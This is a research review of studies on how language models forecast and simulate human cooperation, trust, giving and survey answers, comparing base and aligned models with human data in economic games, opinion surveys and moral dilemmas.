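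In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games in late 2023 and early 2024. Telling a model to play as a selfish or unselfish person changed its choices more than switching to another model or another version of the game did. Ou and colleagues compared the "selfish" models with people who had given away less than a tenth of their money in a dictator game. All three models showed less trust and returned less money than these people did. The models exaggerated how badly selfish people behave, but only when told to play a selfish person.

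Newer models can look much less generous than GPT-4 did. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing a treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people given the same scenarios. People judged their own share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study. In some scenarios, a player could help another pirate by swapping shares at their own expense. A substantial fraction of people did so, but most of the models never did.

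Han and colleagues also found that the wording of the question mattered. When they asked whether the player wanted to swap, instead of whether the share was acceptable, the proportion of people content with their share fell from 73% to 31%. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 25% to 46%. DeepSeek-R1 was judging its own share, so its answers don't show what it would expect a person to accept.

### Cooperation in 121 games

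A model can look accurate or inaccurate in a single game by chance, so a broad set of games is more informative. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used 121 games that more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played in 2014. Two cooperators always earned 10 points each and two defectors 5 each. The payoff for cooperating alone varied from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 15. Some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperation was best whatever the other player did.

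Three small models played each game 20 times. Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave them no human background and compared their choices directly with people's.

| Player | Average cooperation | Difference from people | Typical error in one game | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | −8 points | 18 points | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8% | +9 points | 25 points | 0.79 |
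| Mistral-7B | 72.2% | +24 points | 30 points | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | +2 points | 31 points | 0.78 |

The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared difference. A researcher who used only Llama would find a slightly selfish population, while one who used only Mistral would find a very cooperative one. The Nash equilibrium has almost the right average but the largest typical error, because it predicts far too much cooperation in some games and far too little in others. Qwen followed the equilibrium closely, with a correlation of 0.93. Mistral mostly cooperated unless defecting alone had a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, which is how someone would play if they assumed the other player would cooperate.

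Llama's resemblance to people depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for only the letter of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random across the 121 games. When they let it write a long answer and had Qwen pick out the choice, Llama cooperated more in the games where cooperating is always best. The pattern became clearer when they also told Llama to compare the payoffs step by step. Finally, they had Qwen reject answers with errors of logic or arithmetic, and Llama's choices then looked much like people's.

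Better methods may have uncovered a human-like pattern that noise had hidden, but they may also have created some of the resemblance. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose the step-by-step instructions and the checking prompt that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is the only sensible choice. People also cooperate most in those games, so the selection pushed the models towards the human pattern there, although it didn't use the human rates directly. The researchers also removed words such as "opponent" and told the models that beating the other player earned nothing, because earlier versions had treated the games as contests.

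These are small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may be less sensitive to the procedure. Even so, the study shows that a cooperation rate depends on the procedure as well as the model. A paper using a different procedure could have reported that the same Llama plays at random.

### Whether expectations vary as much as choices

Almost all of this variation is in choices, and forecasts may be steadier. In Yan and colleagues' trust game study, each model's forecasts settled into the same range wherever they started, though the range differed between models. So there is good evidence that models do not all share one expectation, but much weaker evidence that an individual model has no stable expectation.

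Researchers have tested GPT-4o in all three ways with the dictator game. When asked to forecast people's behavior, it predicted more altruism than they showed. It gave 46% of the money when Polachek and colleagues told it to respond as a human, and exactly half when Wang and colleagues had it play without that instruction. These results agree quite well, which counts against the idea that the answer depends entirely on the question. They could still have different causes, since a model might give half of its own money out of politeness but predict generous gifts because its training data describes them.

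### Three questions for one model

To separate a model's beliefs about people from its own preferences, researchers would have to ask it three questions about the same game. In the ultimatum game, they would ask how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer, then how much the model itself would offer, and then how much it would offer after seeing the real acceptance rates.

If the real rates are those in the first table, and the model offers 5 dollars when given no information about them, its other answers would help explain that offer.

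| Predicted acceptance of 4 dollars | Offer without information | Offer with the real rates | Likely reason for offering 5 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 dollars | 4 dollars | It expected people to reject too often |
| 90% | 5 dollars | 4 dollars | It had an accurate expectation but did not use it |
| 90% | 5 dollars | 5 dollars | It preferred an equal split or a safer deal |

Only the first model has a mistaken view of people. The second resembles Jev, which could predict its opponent and reply well to a known move but failed when it had to do both at once. A dictator game would help separate kindness from caution in the third, because a player who only wants a safe deal has no reason to give anything there. Asking each model which offer earns the most at the real rates would also help check whether it can do the arithmetic.

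Researchers should ask the questions in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, so that one answer can't influence the next. They should also word each question several ways, because one repeated sentence changed Kimi's offers. Human participants should read the same instructions, and ideally the games would be new.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues have already had Llama play 320 further games with payoffs that the festival visitors never faced, and have registered a plan for testing its choices against people's. Asking Llama to forecast how many people will cooperate in those games, before people play them, would show whether its own choices reflect what it expects of people.

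## Whether the bias comes from the text or from later training

Capraro and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's generous forecasts came from its training text or from later training on people's ratings. Comparing a base model with the aligned model built from it should help answer this.

If written text teaches models to expect the worst of people, base models should have the most negative signed errors, since no later training has corrected them. If raters' preferences make models expect too much kindness, a positive error should appear or grow in the aligned version. Both effects could occur in one model. A base model that predicts worse behavior than people show might become accurate after a little preference training and overestimate people's kindness after more, so an accurate chatbot would not prove that its training text portrayed people accurately.

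Several teams have compared base and aligned models with people. Most asked which version predicts people's behavior better, rather than whether either version predicts worse behavior than people show.

### Which version predicts people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with aligned models from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product 20 times, and a buyer decides each time whether to buy it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The other decisions came from ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of a coordination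 game.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the participant's role and the history of the game, and stopped the prompt just before the participant's answer. They then read off the probability that the model gave to each possible answer as the next word, rather than having it write out a forecast. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/0.90, or 60%.

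Shapira and colleagues correlated these predictions with what people did and judged the version with the higher correlation to be the better predictor. They left out pairs in which either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid answers or both models predicted poorly. They also ran the same comparison on games played only once and on choices between lotteries.

| Decisions predicted | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
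|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the multi-round games, the base model was the better predictor of people's behavior nearly ten times as often as the version with later training. The 235 pairs are not independent tests, because many are different sizes of the same model, but the base models' advantage appeared in all 23 model families. It was large in some games, with a median gap in correlation of 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation among the biggest models. The chat format did not fully explain the advantage, because base models still predicted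 better about five times as often when both versions were given identical prompts.

Aligned models predicted people's choices better than base models in the first round, in 2,416 one-shot games and on 1,001 lottery problems. This rules out the explanation that later training just damages a model's knowledge of people. Shapira and colleagues conclude that aligned models predict what people approve of, while base models predict what people do, including bluffing and retaliation. Such behaviour needs a history of play, so the difference shows only after the first round.

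The advantage may simply come from continuing a pattern, which base models learn to do. From the second round on, the prompt can include the participant's own earlier choices. A buyer who has refused nine times will probably refuse a tenth time, and a model can predict this without any general expectation about how people behave. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from using the history, from modelling the opponent or from the unfamiliarity of the games. The participants' opponents were language models, although the participants did not know this for certain, so the data show how people respond to a machine's offers.

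The results of a much larger study fit the more mundane explanation fairly well. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) assembled 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models gave the participants' actual answers a higher probability than aligned models did in almost every comparison, and in every type of experiment, not only in games. Each prompt contained a participant's whole session up to that point, so for most predictions the models could use the participant's earlier answers.

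The disadvantage of aligned models was small but increased in newer ones. In the Qwen family, the standardised difference rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving. Binz and colleagues found that aligned models' most likely answers matched people's less often than base models' did, so overconfidence alone does not explain the disadvantage. They also tested Centaur, a model trained further on people's choices in experiments, and it predicted new experiments better than its base model. Later training can therefore improve predictions of people if it rewards predicting them.

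### Kind or calculating

"Normative" can describe two mistakes, which this report treats separately. A model might predict the choice raters find decent, such as cooperating, or the choice a textbook recommends, which is defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Shapira and colleagues describe the training as favouring cooperative and fair answers, but their direct evidence is of a shift toward the choices textbooks recommend.

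In the one-shot games, the models' predictions had an average correlation with the Nash equilibrium of 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. The correlation for people's own choices was 0.62, so aligned models followed the equilibrium less closely than people did. The difference between aligned and base models resembles the overestimate of rationality in forecasts of gambling, but aligned models may have done better in these comparisons because they understood the payoffs better, without exaggerating how rational people are.

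These results also do not show whether either version is cynical. The contest used correlation, which stays the same if every prediction is off by the same amount in the same direction, and Binz and colleagues' measure of probability does not record the direction of an error.

### How preference training could shift a prediction

Shapira and colleagues give a formula for the direction in which training might push. In a common form of preference training, the model earns a reward for answers that raters like and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $x$ and $r(x)$ is the reward for that answer, the best possible result of the training is

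$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. The sign $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that a base model cooperates 50% of the time, that cooperating earns a reward of 1 and defecting 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight on cooperating is $0.5 \times e^{2} = 3.69$, and the weight on defecting is $0.5 \times e^{0} = 0.5$. The trained model therefore cooperates with probability

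$$\frac{3.69}{3.69 + 0.5} = 0.88$$

A modest preference among raters has raised cooperation from 50% to 88%. With $\beta = 2$, the same preference would raise it to only 62%.

The formula also shows how a base model that underpredicts cooperation could become a chatbot that overpredicts it. With the rewards above and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If people cooperate 49% of the time and the base model predicts 20%, its signed error is −29 points. Training would move the prediction to 65%, an error of +16 points. With $\beta$ at about 0.74, the two biases would cancel and the finished model would appear unbiased.

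Real training only approximates this result, and it usually begins with a stage the formula does not describe, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A more basic difficulty is that the reward is for the answer the model writes. Raters may prefer "I cooperate" when the model plays a game, but when someone asks it how many of 100 people would cooperate, the formula gives no reason for "70" to earn a higher reward than "40".

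Later training could inflate forecasts of how well people behave if raters prefer flattering numbers, whether or not they are true. Training might also change how the model itself behaves, and this could affect its estimates of others, for example if it uses its own likely choice to predict theirs. If raters checked forecasts against real results, the same training method would push forecasts towards the truth.

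Shapira and colleagues' usual prompt put the model in the participant's place, which is closer to what this report calls simulation than to prediction, so a preference for agreeable conduct could affect the answer directly. When they asked the models to predict what a human would do, base models still won, by 105 to 3.

A model's conduct can also change while its forecasts stay the same. Kumar and colleagues told their copies of Qwen3-32B about an AI user who had treated ten earlier partners generously. Copies trained on text about helpful users sent this user about 8.60 of their 10 dollars, while copies trained on text about exploitative users sent 3.70. Both predicted that the user would return about 15 dollars if they sent all 10.

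### How much base models give and cooperate

No published study seems to compare average forecasts of cooperation or giving from both a base model and its aligned version with the real human rate. The closest evidence comes from simulations and from games that models play themselves.

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had base models produce long life stories by answering interview questions. They matched each invented person to a real participant in studies where American Democrats and Republicans gave or sent money to members of their own party and the other. They focused on the gap between parties, but also published the amounts for one model, Mistral-Small. Averaging over the four pairings of giver and recipient gives a signed error for each study, in the money units of the original games.

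| Game and year of the setting | People | Base model | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 3.2 | 3.9 | +0.7 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 3.9 | 4.1 | +0.3 |

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that base models are very cynical, since the only negative error is small, but it covers only one model and four studies. Moon and colleagues also used an aligned model to discard implausible answers, which may have removed some of the nastier answers. When they left out both that check and the date of the study, the errors were +1.0, −0.5, −0.1 and +0.6, which is no more cynical overall.

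Moon and colleagues expect aligned models to do worse because later training weakens or removes negative human traits. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where every child is above average. They cite a study in which aligned models invented people with strikingly few hardships or social difficulties. They also show that aligned models give real Reddit posts a much lower probability than base models do. That difference could come from style as much as from kindness, since a model that has learned to write tidy answers will be worse at predicting both rude posts and badly punctuated ones. Neither finding involves predicting what people do with money.

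The largest comparison of cooperation at different stages of training points to the opposite conclusion. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open models as base models, after training on example answers, and after training on preferences or rewards. Copies of a model played each other for 200 rounds and could see the previous 40. In one game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of three players could pay to give money to the other two. The table averages the published cooperation rates over the different payoffs.

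| Model family | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| OLMo-3 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| **Average** | **54%** | **14%** | **10%** |

On average, later training made the models far less cooperative, and most of the drop came from training on example answers, before any preference training. Taken at face value, this result contradicts both the claim that text makes models cynical and the claim that later training makes them too kind.

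It is risky to take the base models' average cooperation rate of 54% at face value, because their choices hardly responded to the game. The SmolLM2 base model cooperated about 99% of the time or more in five games, at every payoff. In another game, where players claim sums of money and the lowest claim is the selfish choice, it claimed almost the minimum. A fixed habit, such as repeating whichever option it had picked before, might explain both results better than generosity. The human-looking average combines three models that nearly always cooperated, two that almost never did, and two in between.

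The effect of later training also depends on the length of the game. When a public goods game had a single decision, the models cooperated almost 9 points more after preference or reward training than after training on example answers alone. This difference disappeared in the 200-round version. Preference training may make a model more cooperative in its first move but not over many rounds.

Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron family through seven stages of training. Average cooperation in single decisions across five games was 55% in the base model, 40% after training on example answers, and 56% after training on human preferences. It rose to 67% after training to follow instructions exactly, then ended at 62% after further training on mathematics and code. Comparing only the base model with the preference-trained one would show almost no change and miss the drop between them.

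The wording of a game also affects how much models cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four aligned models in the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round. Even in Llama-3-8B, the probability of cooperating reached 95% near the end of its 32 layers, then fell to 39% in the final layer.

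When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, the models no longer cooperated constantly. They seem to have reacted to the pleasant word more than to the situation. People may react to such words too, as players in dictator games did when the instructions mentioned stealing, so a comparison between models and people has to use the same labels for both.

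### What happens when the text changes

Studies of existing models can't show how different training text would have changed them. Kumar and colleagues tested this by mixing documents about exploitative users into ordinary web text. When these documents made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. A fairly small amount of writing can therefore change what a model states about people.

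Models trained on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault did not pick up the cynical beliefs. If this result holds more widely, a corpus full of accounts of earthquakes and disease would not make a model expect people to be selfish, and the skew that matters would be in how often text describes people as behaving badly.

The experiment still doesn't test the effect of ordinary training text. The invented documents often presented exploitation as an established finding about AI users, while newspapers convey a bleak picture mostly through their choice of stories. The models were also trained on these documents after they had become assistants. Normally, assistant training comes after the text and may hide whatever the text taught.

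### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would vary the text and the later training separately. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for errors of logic and judgment, though not for cynicism. It gave different base models the same later training, and gave the same base model different later training. An error probably comes from the original text if it depends on which base model was used, and from the later training if it depends on which training data was used.

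*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the developer explained more of the variation in models' cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation did. But developers choose both the text and the later training, so this finding doesn't show which of the two the variation comes from.

For cynicism, researchers could train two base models on the same amount of text, but include many more accounts of selfish behaviour in one model's text. Both models would then get ordinary preference training. At every stage, the models would forecast how many of 100 people cooperate in new games, and people would play the same games. Suppose that 50% of people cooperate, that the selfish text lowers a base model's forecast to 30%, and that preference training changes forecasts as in the worked example above. The signed errors, in percentage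 points, would be as follows.

| What affects forecasts | Base, selfish text | Base, ordinary text | Aligned, selfish text | Aligned, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Only later training | 0 | 0 | +38 | +38 |
| Both | −20 | 0 | +26 | +38 |

A third group of models, rewarded for accurate forecasts instead of being given ordinary preference training, would show whether later training can remove the error without making the models predict that people behave better than they do. The games should include some in which most people cooperate and some in which few do.

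The questions would need careful wording because base models do not reliably answer questions. When Shapira and colleagues removed the rigid format at the end of their prompts, the probability that the base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. A sentence for the model to finish, such as "Of the 100 participants, the number who chose option A was", would suit both versions. Giving the options neutral labels and varying their order would reduce the influence of pleasant words and fixed habits.

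Measuring the error at each stage of training would cost much less than training new base models. The developers of OLMo-3 have released its base, example-trained and preference-trained versions. Liu and colleagues have already had all three play the games, but nobody has yet asked the models how many people would cooperate.

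## How models predict survey answers and moral choices

Three standard survey questions ask whether most people are trustworthy, fair and helpful. Researchers usually have a model answer them on behalf of a described person, so the answers are estimates of that person's opinion and don't directly test whether the model has a cynical prior. If it answers 3 out of 10 for a German nurse who would have said 5, it has underestimated her trust in other people, but it hasn't predicted how anyone behaves. Trust and behavior are related, since people are more likely to report a lost wallet they've been given in countries where survey answers are more trusting. But a model could still predict trust accurately and be wrong about behavior, or the reverse.

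### Whether most people can be trusted

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on all three questions and 39 others on subjects such as politics, health and immigration. All 42 questions came from the European Social Survey. Wang took 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries, described each in a paragraph covering 20 facts, such as age, income and political views, and had the models answer as that person. In another version, the models predicted how the person would answer.

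The country's name improved Qwen's predictions far more than anything else in the description. When the description included only a person's gender, age and birth year, Qwen's average answers for the 30 countries had almost no relation to the real averages, with a median correlation of −0.03 across the questions. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone did just as well, while the full description lowered the correlation to 0.44.

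Wang also tested the full description with the wrong country name. On questions where a higher number means more of the thing asked about, the median correlation was 0.56 when the description named the right country, 0.40 when it named no country and 0.34 when it named a wrong one. The model therefore used the name, although it didn't simply switch to the opinions of the country named.

The models could barely predict how people within a country differed. The median correlation between a person's real answer and the simulated one was below 0.03 for both models, while a simple regression on five facts about each person reached 0.21. Wang repeated a run and found that about 95% of the variation among Qwen's simulated people in the same country was random. Even the country averages were not very useful, because the average of a country's neighbours ranked countries about as well as the best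 description did and came much closer to the real values.

The paper does not give signed errors for the three trust questions, so it doesn't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated Europeans' trust. Anyone could calculate these errors from the raw answers, which Wang has released. Averaged across all 42 questions, Qwen's answers were too high in every country, by between 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. This isn't evidence of optimism, because a higher number is the worse answer on some questions, such as the health question, where 1 means very good health and 5 means very bad.

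A single signed error for each trust question could also mislead, because Qwen made countries too similar. On the median question, the spread of its country averages was 28% of the real spread. Suppose that the average answer to a trust question is 3 in one country and 7 in another, where higher numbers mean more trust. A model that gets the midpoint right but shrinks the distance to 28% will give about 4.4 and 5.6. It overestimates trust by 1.4 points in the first country and underestimates it by 1.4 points in the second, so a study of only one country would find a bias that is reversed in the other.

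Another problem in Wang's results is that Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. In most of these, the numbers ran against the wording and the prompt gave only a bare range such as 1 to 5. Explaining in words what the two ends meant largely fixed this. The trust questions already included such an explanation, so the problem probably does not affect them.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) put the same three questions about Americans to larger and newer models, along with seven others from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The models were two Llama models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores for the trust questions measure accuracy and similarity, so they too don't show whether the models expected too much or too little trust. On the American questions overall, none of the models predicted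 individual answers better than a table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics.

The models predicted the overall distribution of answers much better when Chen and colleagues had them give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. The distance between Sonnet's distribution and the real one fell from 0.082 to 0.017, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Making models choose one answer can distort a test of cynicism. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain background say that you can't be too careful with others. If a model estimates that share correctly but always gives the most likely answer, everyone in its simulated sample will say so, and the sample will look much more distrustful than the real group.

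Giving a model more detail about people doesn't reliably improve its predictions. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two small models in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* and found that adding personal details to prompts brought no clear overall gain and made many answers worse. Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins, which are simulations of specific real people, don't yet reproduce those people's views either.

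### Answers that look good

People in surveys sometimes give the answer that looks good instead of the true one, which researchers call social desirability bias. Silicon samples, which are survey responses simulated by language models, seem to show even more of this bias. If so, they would make people look more tolerant and public-spirited than they are, which is the opposite of a cynical error.

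Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured this with ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey. They invented 5,441 respondents, had three models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) answer for them, and compared the answers with those of the same number of real people. They also labelled each answer. For example, on whether the government should spend more to help people pay for health insurance, they labelled "increase" socially desirable, "decrease" undesirable and "no change" safe.

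Most studies of silicon samples report only how far the simulated answers are from the real ones. Chapala and colleagues added a signed measure that is positive when the models lean further towards desirable answers than people do. With the survey's original wording, the models showed a persistent bias towards desirable answers.

They then tried four ways to reduce it. One reworded the questions in neutral language and asked what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think. Another reversed the meaning of the questions. The last two added instructions, one encouraging analytical reasoning and the other sincerity. Rewording brought the answers closer to real ones for two of the three models, reversal had mixed results, and the added instructions didn't consistently help.

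Most of these improvements may not carry over to other questions, because ten questions are too few to show a general effect. The most reliable result came from only changing "you" to "this respondent". For the smaller Llama, this reduced both the overall distance from real answers and the lean towards desirable ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, it reliably reduced only the lean.

Asking a model to describe a person, instead of speaking as that person, turns a simulation into a prediction. If the model gives more flattering answers when it speaks as the person, then part of the generosity in simulations comes from how it plays a role and is weak evidence of what it expects of people. Wang found almost no difference between the two ways of asking Qwen, but measured it with correlations, which would miss a shift that made every answer more flattering by the same amount.

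The result is harder to interpret because, on every question where one answer was clearly more desirable, that answer was also more left-leaning. The models may therefore have favored left-leaning answers rather than desirable ones. The questions about drug addiction and gender roles divide the left and right least, so they are the best ones for telling the two explanations apart.

The real answers are also an imperfect standard, because people tend to answer in ways that make them look better. A silicon sample that matched the survey exactly would reproduce this bias. If respondents overstate their support for helping the poor by 5 points and a model overstates it by another 5, the model is off by 10 points but differs from the survey by only 5. The questions are also about policies, and someone who supports more public spending on health insurance may still keep all the money in a dictator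 game.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

Models can also make people seem nastier than they are, especially when the description mentions a political party. In 2023, political scientists had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answer as 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The answers were ratings of how warmly each person felt towards various groups, from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

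The simulated averages looked reasonable for the whole sample but were too extreme for partisans. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The errors were often 10 to 20 degrees. Overall, simulated partisans rated their own party about 60 degrees warmer than the other one, compared with about 55 degrees for real partisans.

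The model overstated hostility by a modest 5 degrees, but it also made partisans too alike. The standard deviation of the gap between the two ratings was 31 degrees for real partisans and 16 for simulated ones. If both groups roughly follow a bell curve, about 13% of real partisans rated their own party less than 20 degrees above the other party, or even below it, compared with under 1% of simulated ones. The signed error of the average would not show most of this difference.

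One possible explanation is that the model answers as outsiders imagine a partisan would. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) asked whether a simulated Democrat answers as real Democrats do or as Republicans think Democrats do. The difference matters because people have exaggerated ideas about the other party. Both Democrats and Republicans, for example, overestimate how willing the other side is to undermine democracy. A model that learned about Republicans mostly from their opponents' writing would repeat that mistake.

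Real hostility between Democrats and Republicans is already substantial. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, they rated members of both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Each party's members received ratings about 1.6 points higher from their own side than from their opponents, a difference more than twice the typical spread of answers within a party.

To simulate these attitudes better, Kang and colleagues used the same kind of interview-style life stories that Moon and colleagues used in their study of giving between parties. The stories were, on average, about five times as long as those made with an earlier method. Simulated people with these life stories gave answers up to 87% closer to the real distribution than those described by simpler methods, and the gaps between the parties were close to the real ones. The 87% figure measures only distance, so it doesn't show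 whether the simpler descriptions had made partisans too hostile or too mild.

A good simulated partisan should be somewhat cynical about the other party, because real partisans are. A model asked how a typical Democrat thinks Republicans would behave should give the Democrat's exaggerated estimate, which is the correct answer to that question even though it doesn't match how Republicans behave. If the model is asked how Republicans would behave, it should give an accurate estimate. It is easy to confuse the two questions when simulated people talk to each other, because each one's beliefs then affect what the others do.

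Newer models still exaggerate how much politics divides people. In Chen and colleagues' data, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On whether men should go out to work while women look after the home, the figures were about 10% for people and 60 to 69% for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily exaggerate less. These questions don't measure dislike of the other party, so they can't show whether newer models still overstate it.

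### Predicting the results of experiments

Models are better at predicting how people's answers change after they read a message. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in each condition, and calculated the effect of each message from the difference between conditions. This gave 469 effects to compare with the real ones.

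GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of social science experiments and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. The 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. Memorization probably doesn't explain this accuracy, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but it was still similar to that of experts' combined forecasts.

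An earlier test on a single large experiment gave a similar result. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of the experiment, which was on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts, and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

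Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote a commentary on the study. GPT-4 apparently overpredicts how much messages sway people. This is neither cynical nor generous, since a message can push people towards good or bad behaviour.

Success at this task says very little about cynicism, because an effect is a difference. If $e_1$ is the signed error for people who saw the message and $e_0$ the signed error for people who didn't, then

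$$\text{predicted effect} - \text{real effect} = e_1 - e_0$$

Any error that is the same in both groups cancels out. The invented figures below show the share of people who donate after a plain appeal and after a more moving one.

| | Plain appeal | Moving appeal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| First model | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Second model | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

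Both models predict the right direction but an effect twice as large as the real one, much as GPT-4 did. One underestimates donations by 15 to 20 points, and the other overestimates them by 20 to 25. Researchers would need to publish the signed error in each condition, as well as the effects, to show whether GPT-4's predictions are too low or too high.

Accurate predictions of individual answers also don't guarantee accurate estimates of an experiment's effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three inexpensive models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. On a 100-point scale, the models' errors in predicting individual answers were only slightly larger than those of simple regressions (24 to 26 points, against 23 to 24). Their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about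 twice as large as the regressions' (roughly 9 points, against 4).

### What is right, what the model would do, and what people will do

Moral dilemmas raise the same difficulty as economic games, because researchers can ask about them in several ways. For example, if a cashier gives a customer 20 dollars too much change, a researcher could ask a model whether keeping the money is wrong, whether it would return the money itself, or how many of 100 customers would return it. Only the last answer is a forecast of how people behave. A model could reasonably answer that keeping the money is wrong, that it would return it, and that 45 of 100 customers would return it.

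Models agree closely with people on judgments of right and wrong. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 situations with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.95, which is possible even if the model judged every situation more harshly than people did.

The best-known paper on what models would do is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Cheung, Maier and Lieder. They had several models either make decisions in people's place or give people advice. The first of their four studies used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the good of a group, the models chose more altruistically than the participants.

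In the other dilemmas, following a rule, such as one against harming someone, meant giving up a greater overall benefit. The models were more likely than people to prefer doing nothing even when acting would bring more good, a tendency called omission bias. This error is neither clearly cynical nor clearly generous, because refusing to harm one person to save several may look kind to one observer and callous to another.

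In a second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also favoured the word "no". Their decisions could flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to avoid it, while people showed no such bias. A model that tends to say "no" can look selfish when asked "Do you return the money?" and honest when asked "Do you keep the money?". Researchers therefore need to ask each question both ways before they draw conclusions about a model's character.

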